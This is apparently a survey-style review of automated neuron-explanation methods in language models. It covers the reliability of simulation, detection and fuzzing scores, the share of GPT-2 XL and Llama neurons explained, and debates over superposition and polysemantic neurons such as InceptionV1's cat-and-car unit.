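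They replaced groups of neurons, not just single ones, since many neurons have similar explanations. They ranked neurons by the score of an explanation that mentions the concept, then replaced the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent and so on, up to all of them. For comparison, they ranked the neurons at random, and by how closely each neuron's activations followed the concept in the test prompts.

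Replacing neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer no more often than replacing randomly chosen ones, except on numbers, where the explanations did better than chance. Ranking neurons by their activations worked much better on all the tasks. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of replacing every neuron. The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as its explanation would suggest.

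The explanations could still be true despite this result, since they describe only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that does nothing in these tasks might matter in others. The result does count against using high-scoring explanations to decide which neurons to edit. It comes from a single model, though, and Huang and colleagues caution against extending it directly to newer architectures.

### An explanation that holds for only one kind of text

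An explanation can also fit a unit very well on one body of text and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of the vector that represents a sentence in BERT's final layer, rather than feed-forward neurons, but the paper uses the same method of examining top examples.

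The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket. Someone with only one of these datasets would have had a clear and apparently well-supported explanation of the neuron.

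To find out how common this is, the researchers took the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and had two people look for a pattern in each set. They mixed in sets of ten random sentences without telling the annotators which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets and in 14 per cent of the random ones. But across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

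Random directions in BERT's vector space, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, looked just as meaningful as individual neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 82 per cent of them. This makes it hard to argue that a neuron has a special role because its top examples show a clear pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the far end differ from one dataset to the next. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, as one found 1.6 per set and another only 0.56.

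Choosing the dataset that activates a neuron most won't always identify the neuron's true meaning, because in 38 per cent of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top-ten activations overlapped. The researchers found some directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9 per cent of the pairings of a neuron and a common word, the word became either steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the activation rose, in all four datasets.

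A simulation score does not reveal this problem if the scoring text comes from the same corpus as the explainer's examples. For example, the explanation "questions about songs" for neuron 221 could score well in every test on text from Quora.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Researchers can also test a scoring method by making a correct explanation worse, which should lower its score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 measures this way, using vision and language models. The researchers start with labels that show which inputs fit the correct explanation of a unit. They remove half of these labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cats" for a unit that fires on all cats. To imitate one that is too broad, they add false labels to random inputs until the number of labels has doubled.

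The researchers count a measure as passing if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of the tests. The 0.001 threshold is very low. The table shows the results for real units, averaged over eight settings.

| Measure | Score drops when the explanation is too narrow | Score drops when the explanation is too broad |
|---|---|---|
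| Correlation on random inputs | 99% of units | 99.9% of units |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

Recall can't penalize an explanation for being too broad, because it considers only the inputs that activate the unit. "Animals" gets perfect recall for a unit that fires only on dogs. Top-and-random sampling brings correlation closer to recall, because half of the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly. The example of the years 2000 and 2001 shows the same weakness, and the researchers say it explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 for explanations with high simulation scores.

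Most of the failures occur because units fire rarely. In simulated data, every measure except recall passed the test for broad explanations when the unit was active on more than 10 per cent of inputs. When a unit is active less often, a broad explanation makes visible mistakes on few inputs. Detection scoring, which compares equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, presumably has a similar weakness. If a feature is active only on passages about dogs, a random sample of other passages will include few about other animals, so the explanation "animals" will make few mistakes even though it is too broad.

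The researchers consider their tests a minimum requirement for a good measure, so passing them does not prove that a measure is reliable.

### Scoring well without an explanation

A score is evidence about an explanation only if the score would be lower without that explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that ignored both the explanation and the text but could still get high scores from the way researchers had arranged the test data.

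One of these rules, Chen's, applies to GPT-2 XL's neurons. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones, so the rule predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none on the rest. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations.

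GPT-4 did not receive the excerpts in this order, so it can't have used the same trick. Chen also found the rule after looking at the data, which makes its score somewhat optimistic. But the comparison shows that a score of this size requires little information. A rule based only on which excerpts are active, not on which words in them matter, can beat a simulator that was given the explanation.

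The shortcut was larger in fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked tokens. Chen examined 1,001 stored tests of 500 autoencoder features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. Each passage was 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91 per cent of the activating passages. The correct marks therefore nearly always included the middle token, while the incorrect ones almost never did. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that had read the explanations.

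Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code and had to guess which version had produced them. If that guess is wrong and the incorrect marks were in random positions, the rule would be right 88.0 per cent of the time, and its lead over the language models would not be statistically significant. Another rule, which only counts the marks, does not depend on the guess and was right 96.9 per cent of the time. Chen found a similar flaw in the current version of EleutherAI's scoring code, which always marks the same position in non-activating passages.

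It is unclear whether the language models used these patterns. For the first 50 features, Chen found 16 passages per scoring model in which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and each of the three models was right on 14 or 15 of them. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the models relied on the middle token. They may still have relied on the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks works well.

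In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem outside neuron research. When they asked language models to predict a text classifier's answers, explanations of the classifier made only a small difference, apparently because the models could mostly solve the classification task themselves.

### How much scores depend on the set-up

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when a researcher repeats a scoring experiment and alters only details that should not matter. Each experiment used about 250 active features from sparse autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They compared four scores, including simulation, detection and fuzzing, and always used the same version of Google's Gemini as the scorer.

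In separate experiments, they changed the corpus, drew a new random sample of activating examples, switched the explainer, and reworded the explanation. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the set-up changes, and near 0 if a feature's score in one set-up does not help predict its score in another. They treat values above 0.75 as good and below 0.5 as poor. Each table cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then the value for Apertus-8B.

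| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Sample of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to its simulation or detection score, which suggests that these scores depend on its meaning. But drawing a new sample from the same corpus changed the scores so much that the ten highest-scoring features in two samples overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable in every experiment, even when only the wording changed, which is another reason for caution about the earlier finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings.

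Some of the instability could come from real differences between the texts. A feature that is active mostly in computer code should have a different score on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text, where such differences are a much less likely explanation. The intraclass correlation will also be low if the features are all about equally easy to explain, because there are then few lasting differences between them to detect.

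Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different corpora, and average simulation scores stayed between 0.57 and 0.71. Coverage figures are also averages, so they should be more stable than the list of units that pass. But noise spreads the scores out, so if the threshold is high, some units will pass by luck.

Researchers often use average scores to decide which autoencoder design is better. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the design accounted for less than 7 per cent of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the random sample of examples accounted for 59 per cent. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore have little to do with their autoencoders. The study measured how consistent the scores were and did not test whether the explanations were correct. It also did not include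 ordinary neurons, which may behave differently.

### Scores from untrained networks

If high scores show that researchers have understood something a network learned, explanations of a network that has learned nothing should score poorly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers of similar size, then trained sparse autoencoders on its running state in the usual way. In separate tests, they kept the trained word vectors and randomized everything else, or used the weights each Pythia model had before training. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder.

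The fuzzing scores for the random transformers were often close to those for the trained ones, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model they overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that nothing consistent represented the word. Scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, which shows that the method does not produce high scores from pure noise.

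A random transformer still preserves information about its input, because the same word always enters it as the same vector, and random layers scramble this information without destroying it. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on the word "papers", and its explanation correctly mentions the word. Such an explanation can deserve its high score, but it describes a property of the text that any network would represent, trained or not. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random networks might make their inputs more sparse, which would make simple features easier for an autoencoder to find. They could not tell how much each effect contributes.

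They did find a difference between trained and random networks that the scores had not shown. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features mostly responded to only one word or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations.

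Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned features in a trained model, and they call the scores "useful but insufficient proxies". They do not claim that autoencoders fail to find such features. They recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomized network as a baseline. They did not run this test on neurons, so it is unknown how many neurons in a randomized GPT-2 XL would get a good explanation.

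### Scores as a cheap way to rank explanations

Scores can still be useful if they reliably rank better explanations above worse ones, whatever their absolute values mean. Detection and fuzzing also take far less work than carefully testing each explanation. The case for using scores to rank explanations is strongest when the alternatives are clearly wrong.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* provides some of the evidence. The researchers scored every pairing of a candidate explanation with a unit whose function they already knew, such as a unit in the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how consistently the correct pairings scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives nearly 0. Correlation on random inputs was the best measure, at 0.88. Correlation on top-and-random inputs reached 0.66, so even the flawed version is much better than guessing. But these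 units have simple functions, and most of the wrong candidates were the names of other classes, which are easier to rule out than a slightly inaccurate description.

Chen found similar results for GPT-2 XL's neurons. A commercial model called Jev used GPT-4's explanations to predict the neurons' activations, with an average correlation of 0.197. The correlation fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations so that each neuron had another neuron's. Shuffling had a similar effect on autoencoder features, even in passages that Chen had cut at random points to remove the middle-token shortcut. Scores can therefore show that an explanation belongs to the wrong unit, even when correctly matched explanations score low.

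It is less certain that scores can rank units by how well researchers have explained them. Chen scored 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and again on the randomly cut ones. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73). This is hard to reconcile with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that a new sample can completely reshuffle the top features. The two studies used different models, scorers and sampling methods, and Chen warns that a test on 49 features could miss a partial reordering.

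The case for trusting scores is weakest when explanations score similarly. Chen also compared several explanations of the same feature, using ten passages per feature, and the best-scoring explanation differed between the two halves of the text for 25 to 31 per cent of features. A higher score also seems to mean little among explanations that already score well. In Huang and colleagues' sample, where every explanation had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the correlation between that score and F1 was −0.1. Such a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to detect, but the result gives no reason to trust an explanation that scores 0.9 more than one that scores 0.8.

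## What share of neurons did the first surveys explain?

In 2023, OpenAI ran the GPT-4 procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. It reported that over 1,000 of them, or about 0.33 per cent, had an explanation with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Other surveys up to 2024 produced figures from 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, but most of those figures do not measure the share of neurons with a good explanation.

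### The 2023 survey of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons (0.55 per cent) that met the same threshold. This is compatible with OpenAI's "over 1,000", which is only a lower bound.

The often quoted 1.7 per cent would be about 5,200 neurons, though it is easily confused with the figure of 1,700 neurons. It probably refers to neurons scoring above about 0.7. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a top-and-random score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5 per cent of neurons. About 1.5 per cent therefore score above that, and a slightly lower threshold would bring the share to 1.7 per cent.

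If this is right, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 at least triples the share of neurons that count as explained. An explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity (0.8² = 0.64), and one scoring 0.7 accounts for 49 per cent. Neither threshold is a natural boundary between neurons that researchers understand and those they don't.

Both thresholds are also far above the average score over all neurons, which was 0.151 (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). An explanation with that score accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation.

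Explanations scored lower for neurons in later layers. Scores also fell sharply as the OpenAI team moved to larger subject models. OpenAI suggests that the first result may cause the second, because larger models generally have more layers.

Scores improved slowly as explainers got larger. Revising the explanations also helped, as did training the subject model with a sparse activation function, which leaves fewer neurons active at a time.

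Explanations by paid contractors scored better than GPT-4's, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, points out that both scored low. Replacing GPT-4 with human writers would therefore have raised the 2023 figures, but they would still have been low. The same paper finds that GPT-4's explanations are too broad and tend to name a general category where a narrower one would fit the neuron's examples better.

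The neurons that passed were not representative of the model. OpenAI described most of them as not very interesting, and said that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting neurons. To find more interesting ones, the researchers compared explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token and ignores the context. A neuron that the table predicts well mostly responds to particular tokens, while one that it predicts badly may depend on the surrounding text. The team used this comparison to find neurons that respond to similes.

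### Surveys that used other tests

Anthropic had already studied whether a different activation function makes neurons easier to understand. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained language models with a function that multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax, which is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole layer. In a toy layer of three neurons, inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. The strongest neuron keeps most of its value and the others lose nearly all of theirs, which should make the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

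People then rated neurons from both kinds of model without knowing which kind each came from. They could quickly find a clear hypothesis for about 35 per cent of neurons in the ordinary models and 60 per cent in the new ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest model. Elhage and colleagues also warned that the new function might make some concepts easier to find but others harder.

Even the lower of these figures is about a hundred times OpenAI's 0.33 per cent. The models differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the different tests. A rater only has to notice a plausible pattern in a neuron's activity, while an explanation must predict activations token by token to get a high simulation score. In Lee and colleagues' study of prompts, too, people gave high ratings to explanations with low simulation scores.

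Researchers have also surveyed whether the same neurons appear each time a model is trained. Training starts from random weights, so two models with the same design and training data can end up with different neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and measured how closely the activations of every pair of neurons across the models matched. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs.

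Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret, because a neuron that appears in every model is probably useful for predicting text and not an accident of one training run. But researchers may be able to explain more than the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons that are universal. For example, one model might have a single neuron for legal terms, while another has separate neurons for contracts and court cases. All three could have clear explanations even if none has a close counterpart in the other model.

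Some neurons don't seem to fire at all. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models' activation function turns every negative input into zero, so it is easy to tell whether a neuron has fired. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. The researchers call these neurons dead, though some might respond to text outside the collection.

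A survey's result can depend heavily on how it treats dead neurons, which never activate. If 700 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead and researchers can explain 150 of the others, they have explained 15 per cent of all the neurons, or 50 per cent of the live ones. The distinction between dead and live neurons is less clear-cut in GPT-2 XL, because its activation function almost never gives exactly zero.

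### Transluce's descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce published descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. The model has 458,752 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. These are gated neurons, and the team described the positive and negative poles of each one separately, which doubles the number of units to 917,504. The two poles of a neuron were often related. For example, one neuron's most negative activations came in passages about the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones came in passages that mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

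The main change from OpenAI's method was to write many descriptions of each pole and keep the best, because a single attempt is often poor. For one neuron in layer 31, five attempts scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The others suggested technical terms, capital letters or mentions of stability, which could all look reasonable to someone who saw only a few of the examples.

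Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 randomly chosen neurons. They then trained the same model to produce the highest-scoring description directly. The trained model wrote 25 candidates for every pole in the database. It needed about 50 attempts to match the original model's results with 150. For both models, the average score rose quickly over the first few attempts and more slowly after that.

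Scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a simulator. It reads a description and an excerpt and predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. Describing and scoring the whole model cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. They also trained a version of Llama as an explainer, which scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini. Hugging Face hosts the weights of both trained models.

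Scores were much higher in Llama, where the most common ones were close to 0.5 or above, than in GPT-2 XL, where they were close to 0 in most layers. Llama's average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the steady decline with depth in GPT-2 XL is not a general rule. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores formed two separate clusters, with many neurons clearly above the layer's average and many clearly below it, so the average is a poor guide to a typical neuron's score.

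The researchers also compared the automatic descriptions with one person's. Four people tried the task, and the highest scorer, an author of the study, described one pole of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. This annotator could check a description's score and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. On new text, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and the human ones 0.55. In 2023, human explanations had scored higher than GPT-4's.

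The explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the annotator made about three, so its higher scores don't show that it understood the neurons better. The simulator had also learned from descriptions much like the explainer's, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it might have picked up links between wording and activations that make no sense to people. They therefore scored the descriptions again with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model without this training. Both scores fell, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34 for the annotator's.

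The automatic descriptions thus lost more than a third of their score when only the simulator changed. Scores also depend on which excerpts are used. When choosing among candidates, Choi and colleagues scored each pole on the 20 excerpts that activated it most strongly and five random ones, whereas OpenAI had used five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. Because a higher proportion of their excerpts were strongly activating, Choi and colleagues' scores depend less on whether a description wrongly predicts activity elsewhere.

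Choosing the best of 25 candidates may also inflate the scores slightly, because some candidates will fit the scoring text by luck. For 100 neurons, scores on fresh text differed by only 0.04 on average. A more serious limitation is that both the descriptions and the scores rely mostly on strong activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the model behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions may not cover.

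### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table gives the main result of each survey.

| Survey | Model | Unit | Test and threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic's research models | Neuron | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | About 35%, or 60% with softmax linear units |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | Over 1,000 of 307,200 (0.33%) |
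| Huang and colleagues' count, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | About 1,700 (0.55%) |
| Often quoted figure for 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Probably a simulation score of about 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Voita and colleagues, 2023 | OPT, 66 billion parameters | Neuron | Never fires on the test text | Over 70% in some layers |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 models from five random starts | Neuron | Fires on the same inputs in the different models | 1–5% |
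| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neuron pole | Average simulation score of 100 poles, no threshold | 0.61, or 0.38 with an untrained simulator |

Only four of these rows give a share of neurons with an explanation or a clear hypothesis, and three of those concern the same model. The figures for universal and dead neurons measure something else, because a universal neuron might have no good explanation yet and a dead neuron has no activity to explain.

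Transluce reported an average score, which can't be converted into a share of neurons above a threshold without the full distribution. An average of 0.61 could mean that every pole scored 0.61 and none reached 0.8, or that 70 per cent scored 0.87 and the rest scored almost nothing. Transluce described every neuron, but this doesn't amount to 100 per cent coverage, because it published the best description it had found for each pole, however low the score.

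Some of the rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 was probably progress in explaining neurons, since Choi and colleagues found that their prompt format and repeated attempts improved scores on the same neurons. But the two surveys also used different models, simulators and mixtures of text. The fairest comparison would apply both methods to one model and score the results with the same simulator on the same excerpts.

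### What the low figure meant for the neurons themselves

To pass OpenAI's test, a neuron had to follow a pattern that fits into a short phrase. GPT-4 then had to find the pattern from the neuron's strongest examples and apply the phrase correctly to new text. A low score does not show which of these conditions failed. OpenAI noted that some neurons might behave in ways too complicated for a short description.

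Some of the failures arose because GPT-4 was worse than people at writing explanations and, according to Atkinson and Feucht, at simulating neurons.

But another experiment suggests that GPT-4's weakness was not the only reason. The OpenAI team looked for directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) in layer 10 that were easier to explain than the layer's individual neurons. They started with random weights, had GPT-4 explain the resulting direction, and had it predict the direction's activations from the explanation. They then adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to those predictions, asked for a new explanation, and repeated the process.

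The final directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. Evidently, GPT-4 could explain and simulate a suitable unit well, but most individual neurons were not suitable. However, the process moved each direction towards something GPT-4 could predict, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions in its computations, or that a set of them would account for most of what the layer does.

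Huang and colleagues found further evidence that looking at single neurons misses some information. They trained a linear probe, which combines the activations of several neurons to judge whether a text fits an explanation. The table shows the average F1 score for 300 of the best-scoring explanations in GPT-2 XL.

| Neurons in the probe | Neurons with matching or similar explanations | Randomly chosen neurons |
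|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The explanation helps locate the information when the probe uses one neuron, but with 16, random neurons do almost as well. Many neurons therefore carry some information about a concept that their explanations may not mention, and a neuron with a low score could still be part of an understandable group. This doesn't prove that GPT-2 XL combines the neurons in the same way as the probe, because a probe can learn to use information that the model doesn't use.

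The 2023 figure isn't a firm minimum for the share of neurons that researchers understood either, because the explanations that passed often predicted firing that didn't happen or missed firing that did. Some of the 0.33 per cent should arguably have failed a stricter test, and an unknown number of the other neurons would have passed with a better explainer or simulator.

Cammarata's 2026 estimate for a sample of the same neurons is much higher. GPT-2 XL's weights have not changed since 2019, so the difference must come from better tools or a different test.

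## Why do many neurons respond to several different things?

A neuron's explanation can score badly because the neuron responds to things that no short phrase covers. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Unrelated concepts may share a neuron because the network has limited space (superposition). The neuron may have started with one meaning and developed others from it (recursive generalization). Or it may have a single meaning that researchers missed. If superposition is the reason, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the network, usually by training a sparse autoencoder. Otherwise, they can study the neurons directly.

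### Superposition

Under superposition, each concept has its own direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons. These directions overlap because there are more concepts than neurons.

The simplest case has three concepts and two neurons. Three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are 120 degrees from each other, for example:

cats = (0.5, 0.87)  cars = (0.5, −0.87)  music = (−1, 0)

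Each direction has length 1, and any two have an overlap (dot product) of −0.5. The first number in each pair is the first neuron's activation. It is 0.5 for both cats and cars, so anyone who looked at this neuron's top examples would call it a cat-and-car neuron.

A later part of the network detects a concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's direction. If the input is only about cats, the result is 1 for cats and −0.5 for cars and for music. The two false readings, called interference, are negative here, so a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them. The network has then recovered three values from two neurons.

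This works less well when several concepts are present. Cats and cars together give activations of (1, 0), from which the network reads 0.5 for each, half the true value. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

Superposition therefore helps only when concepts are sparse, that is, absent most of the time. Suppose each of the three is present on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others. A network without superposition could represent cats and cars with one neuron each and leave out music. Its squared error would be 1 whenever music was present, or 0.01 on average. The network with superposition makes errors only when concepts occur together, and its average squared error is about 0.00015. If each concept were present on half of all tokens, the average squared error would be 0.50 without superposition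 and 0.56 with it, so leaving out music would be better.

Random directions overlap less in larger layers. In a GPT-2 XL layer, which has 6,400 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√6,400, or 0.0125. The layer could therefore hold many more than 6,400 directions with little interference, as long as few concepts are present at once.

Concepts can share a neuron in this way without having anything in common, as long as they rarely occur together. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata compares the result to a knot. The network could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so we can learn almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron.

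### Recursive generalization

Cammarata helped to establish this view and now believes that it is mostly wrong. He thinks a neuron gains additional meanings the way a tree branch grows smaller branches. In one of his examples, a neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is short, since "diy" contains "iy" and means "do it yourself", but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that it mixed a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase.

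The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since watched them develop in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Its late layers were notorious for neurons that nobody could interpret. He retrained the original design, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw them spreading into "reasonable, adjacent territory". He attributes the difficulty of interpreting them to the network's design. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

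Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition comes from training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, networks with too few neurons should combine unrelated concepts more, but he reports that this didn't happen. The small networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars of many kinds, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds of car.

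This is an informal essay, though, and he relies largely on his own judgement of what is legible. An image classifier also has a much narrower task than a language model. It may have fewer concepts to represent per neuron, and so less need for superposition. The result might not carry over to language models.

Whether recursive generalization makes a neuron's meanings "one thing" is a separate question. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He and Cammarata could agree on everything the "iy" neuron does and how it came to do it, but still count its meanings differently.

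### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known neuron that mixes unrelated concepts is InceptionV1's 4e:55. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual description, that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, Chris Olah and their co-authors presented it as a clear example of such a neuron in a 2020 paper.

Cammarata now thinks that 4e:55 responds to V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate it, and IBTimes UK adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. Round shapes inhibit it, and according to the Hindustan Times it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after studying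 the model for thousands of hours. He also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

The pool table and the flames are good evidence for this reading, because the old description of a neuron for cats and cars would not have predicted them. Cat legs fit it less obviously. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron detects only V shapes. To test which claim is right, researchers could show the network plain V shapes, as well as cats and cars with the pointed outline removed. If the neuron fired much less on the plain shapes than on a cat's face with the same outline, it would be responding to something about cats as well.

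The 2020 paper also contained the first published example of superposition in a circuit. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs in the next layer. The paper interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it, much as the toy network recovers three concepts from two neurons. Cammarata has since looked for later neurons that recover the car feature from the dog neurons and found none. Without them, the connection isn't storage, and he attributes it to ordinary generalization. As far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit with this structure.

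Other work on the same network supports superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into separate features. But an autoencoder might also split a neuron that has one broad meaning. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, cats and cars would still be two groups among its inputs, and an autoencoder trained to find separate features could well separate them.

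### When the description is at fault

In an account quoted by thezvi, Cammarata describes finding a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Base64 rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so "pro" becomes "cHJv" and a reader can't see the "pr". When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr". The neuron had looked polysemantic only because the model detected "pr" in text he couldn't read.

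In other cases, a tool analyzes the wrong part of the text. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It often fired because the word "boat" was about to come next, which his tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 fires in two unrelated passages, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, it adds "John" to the output. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of the neuron covers only when it activates, and doesn't mention John.

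Some concepts may have no familiar name. A comment on the Alignment Forum gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and examines part of a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The researcher would see a strange mixture of examples, although a physicist might recognize the concept immediately.

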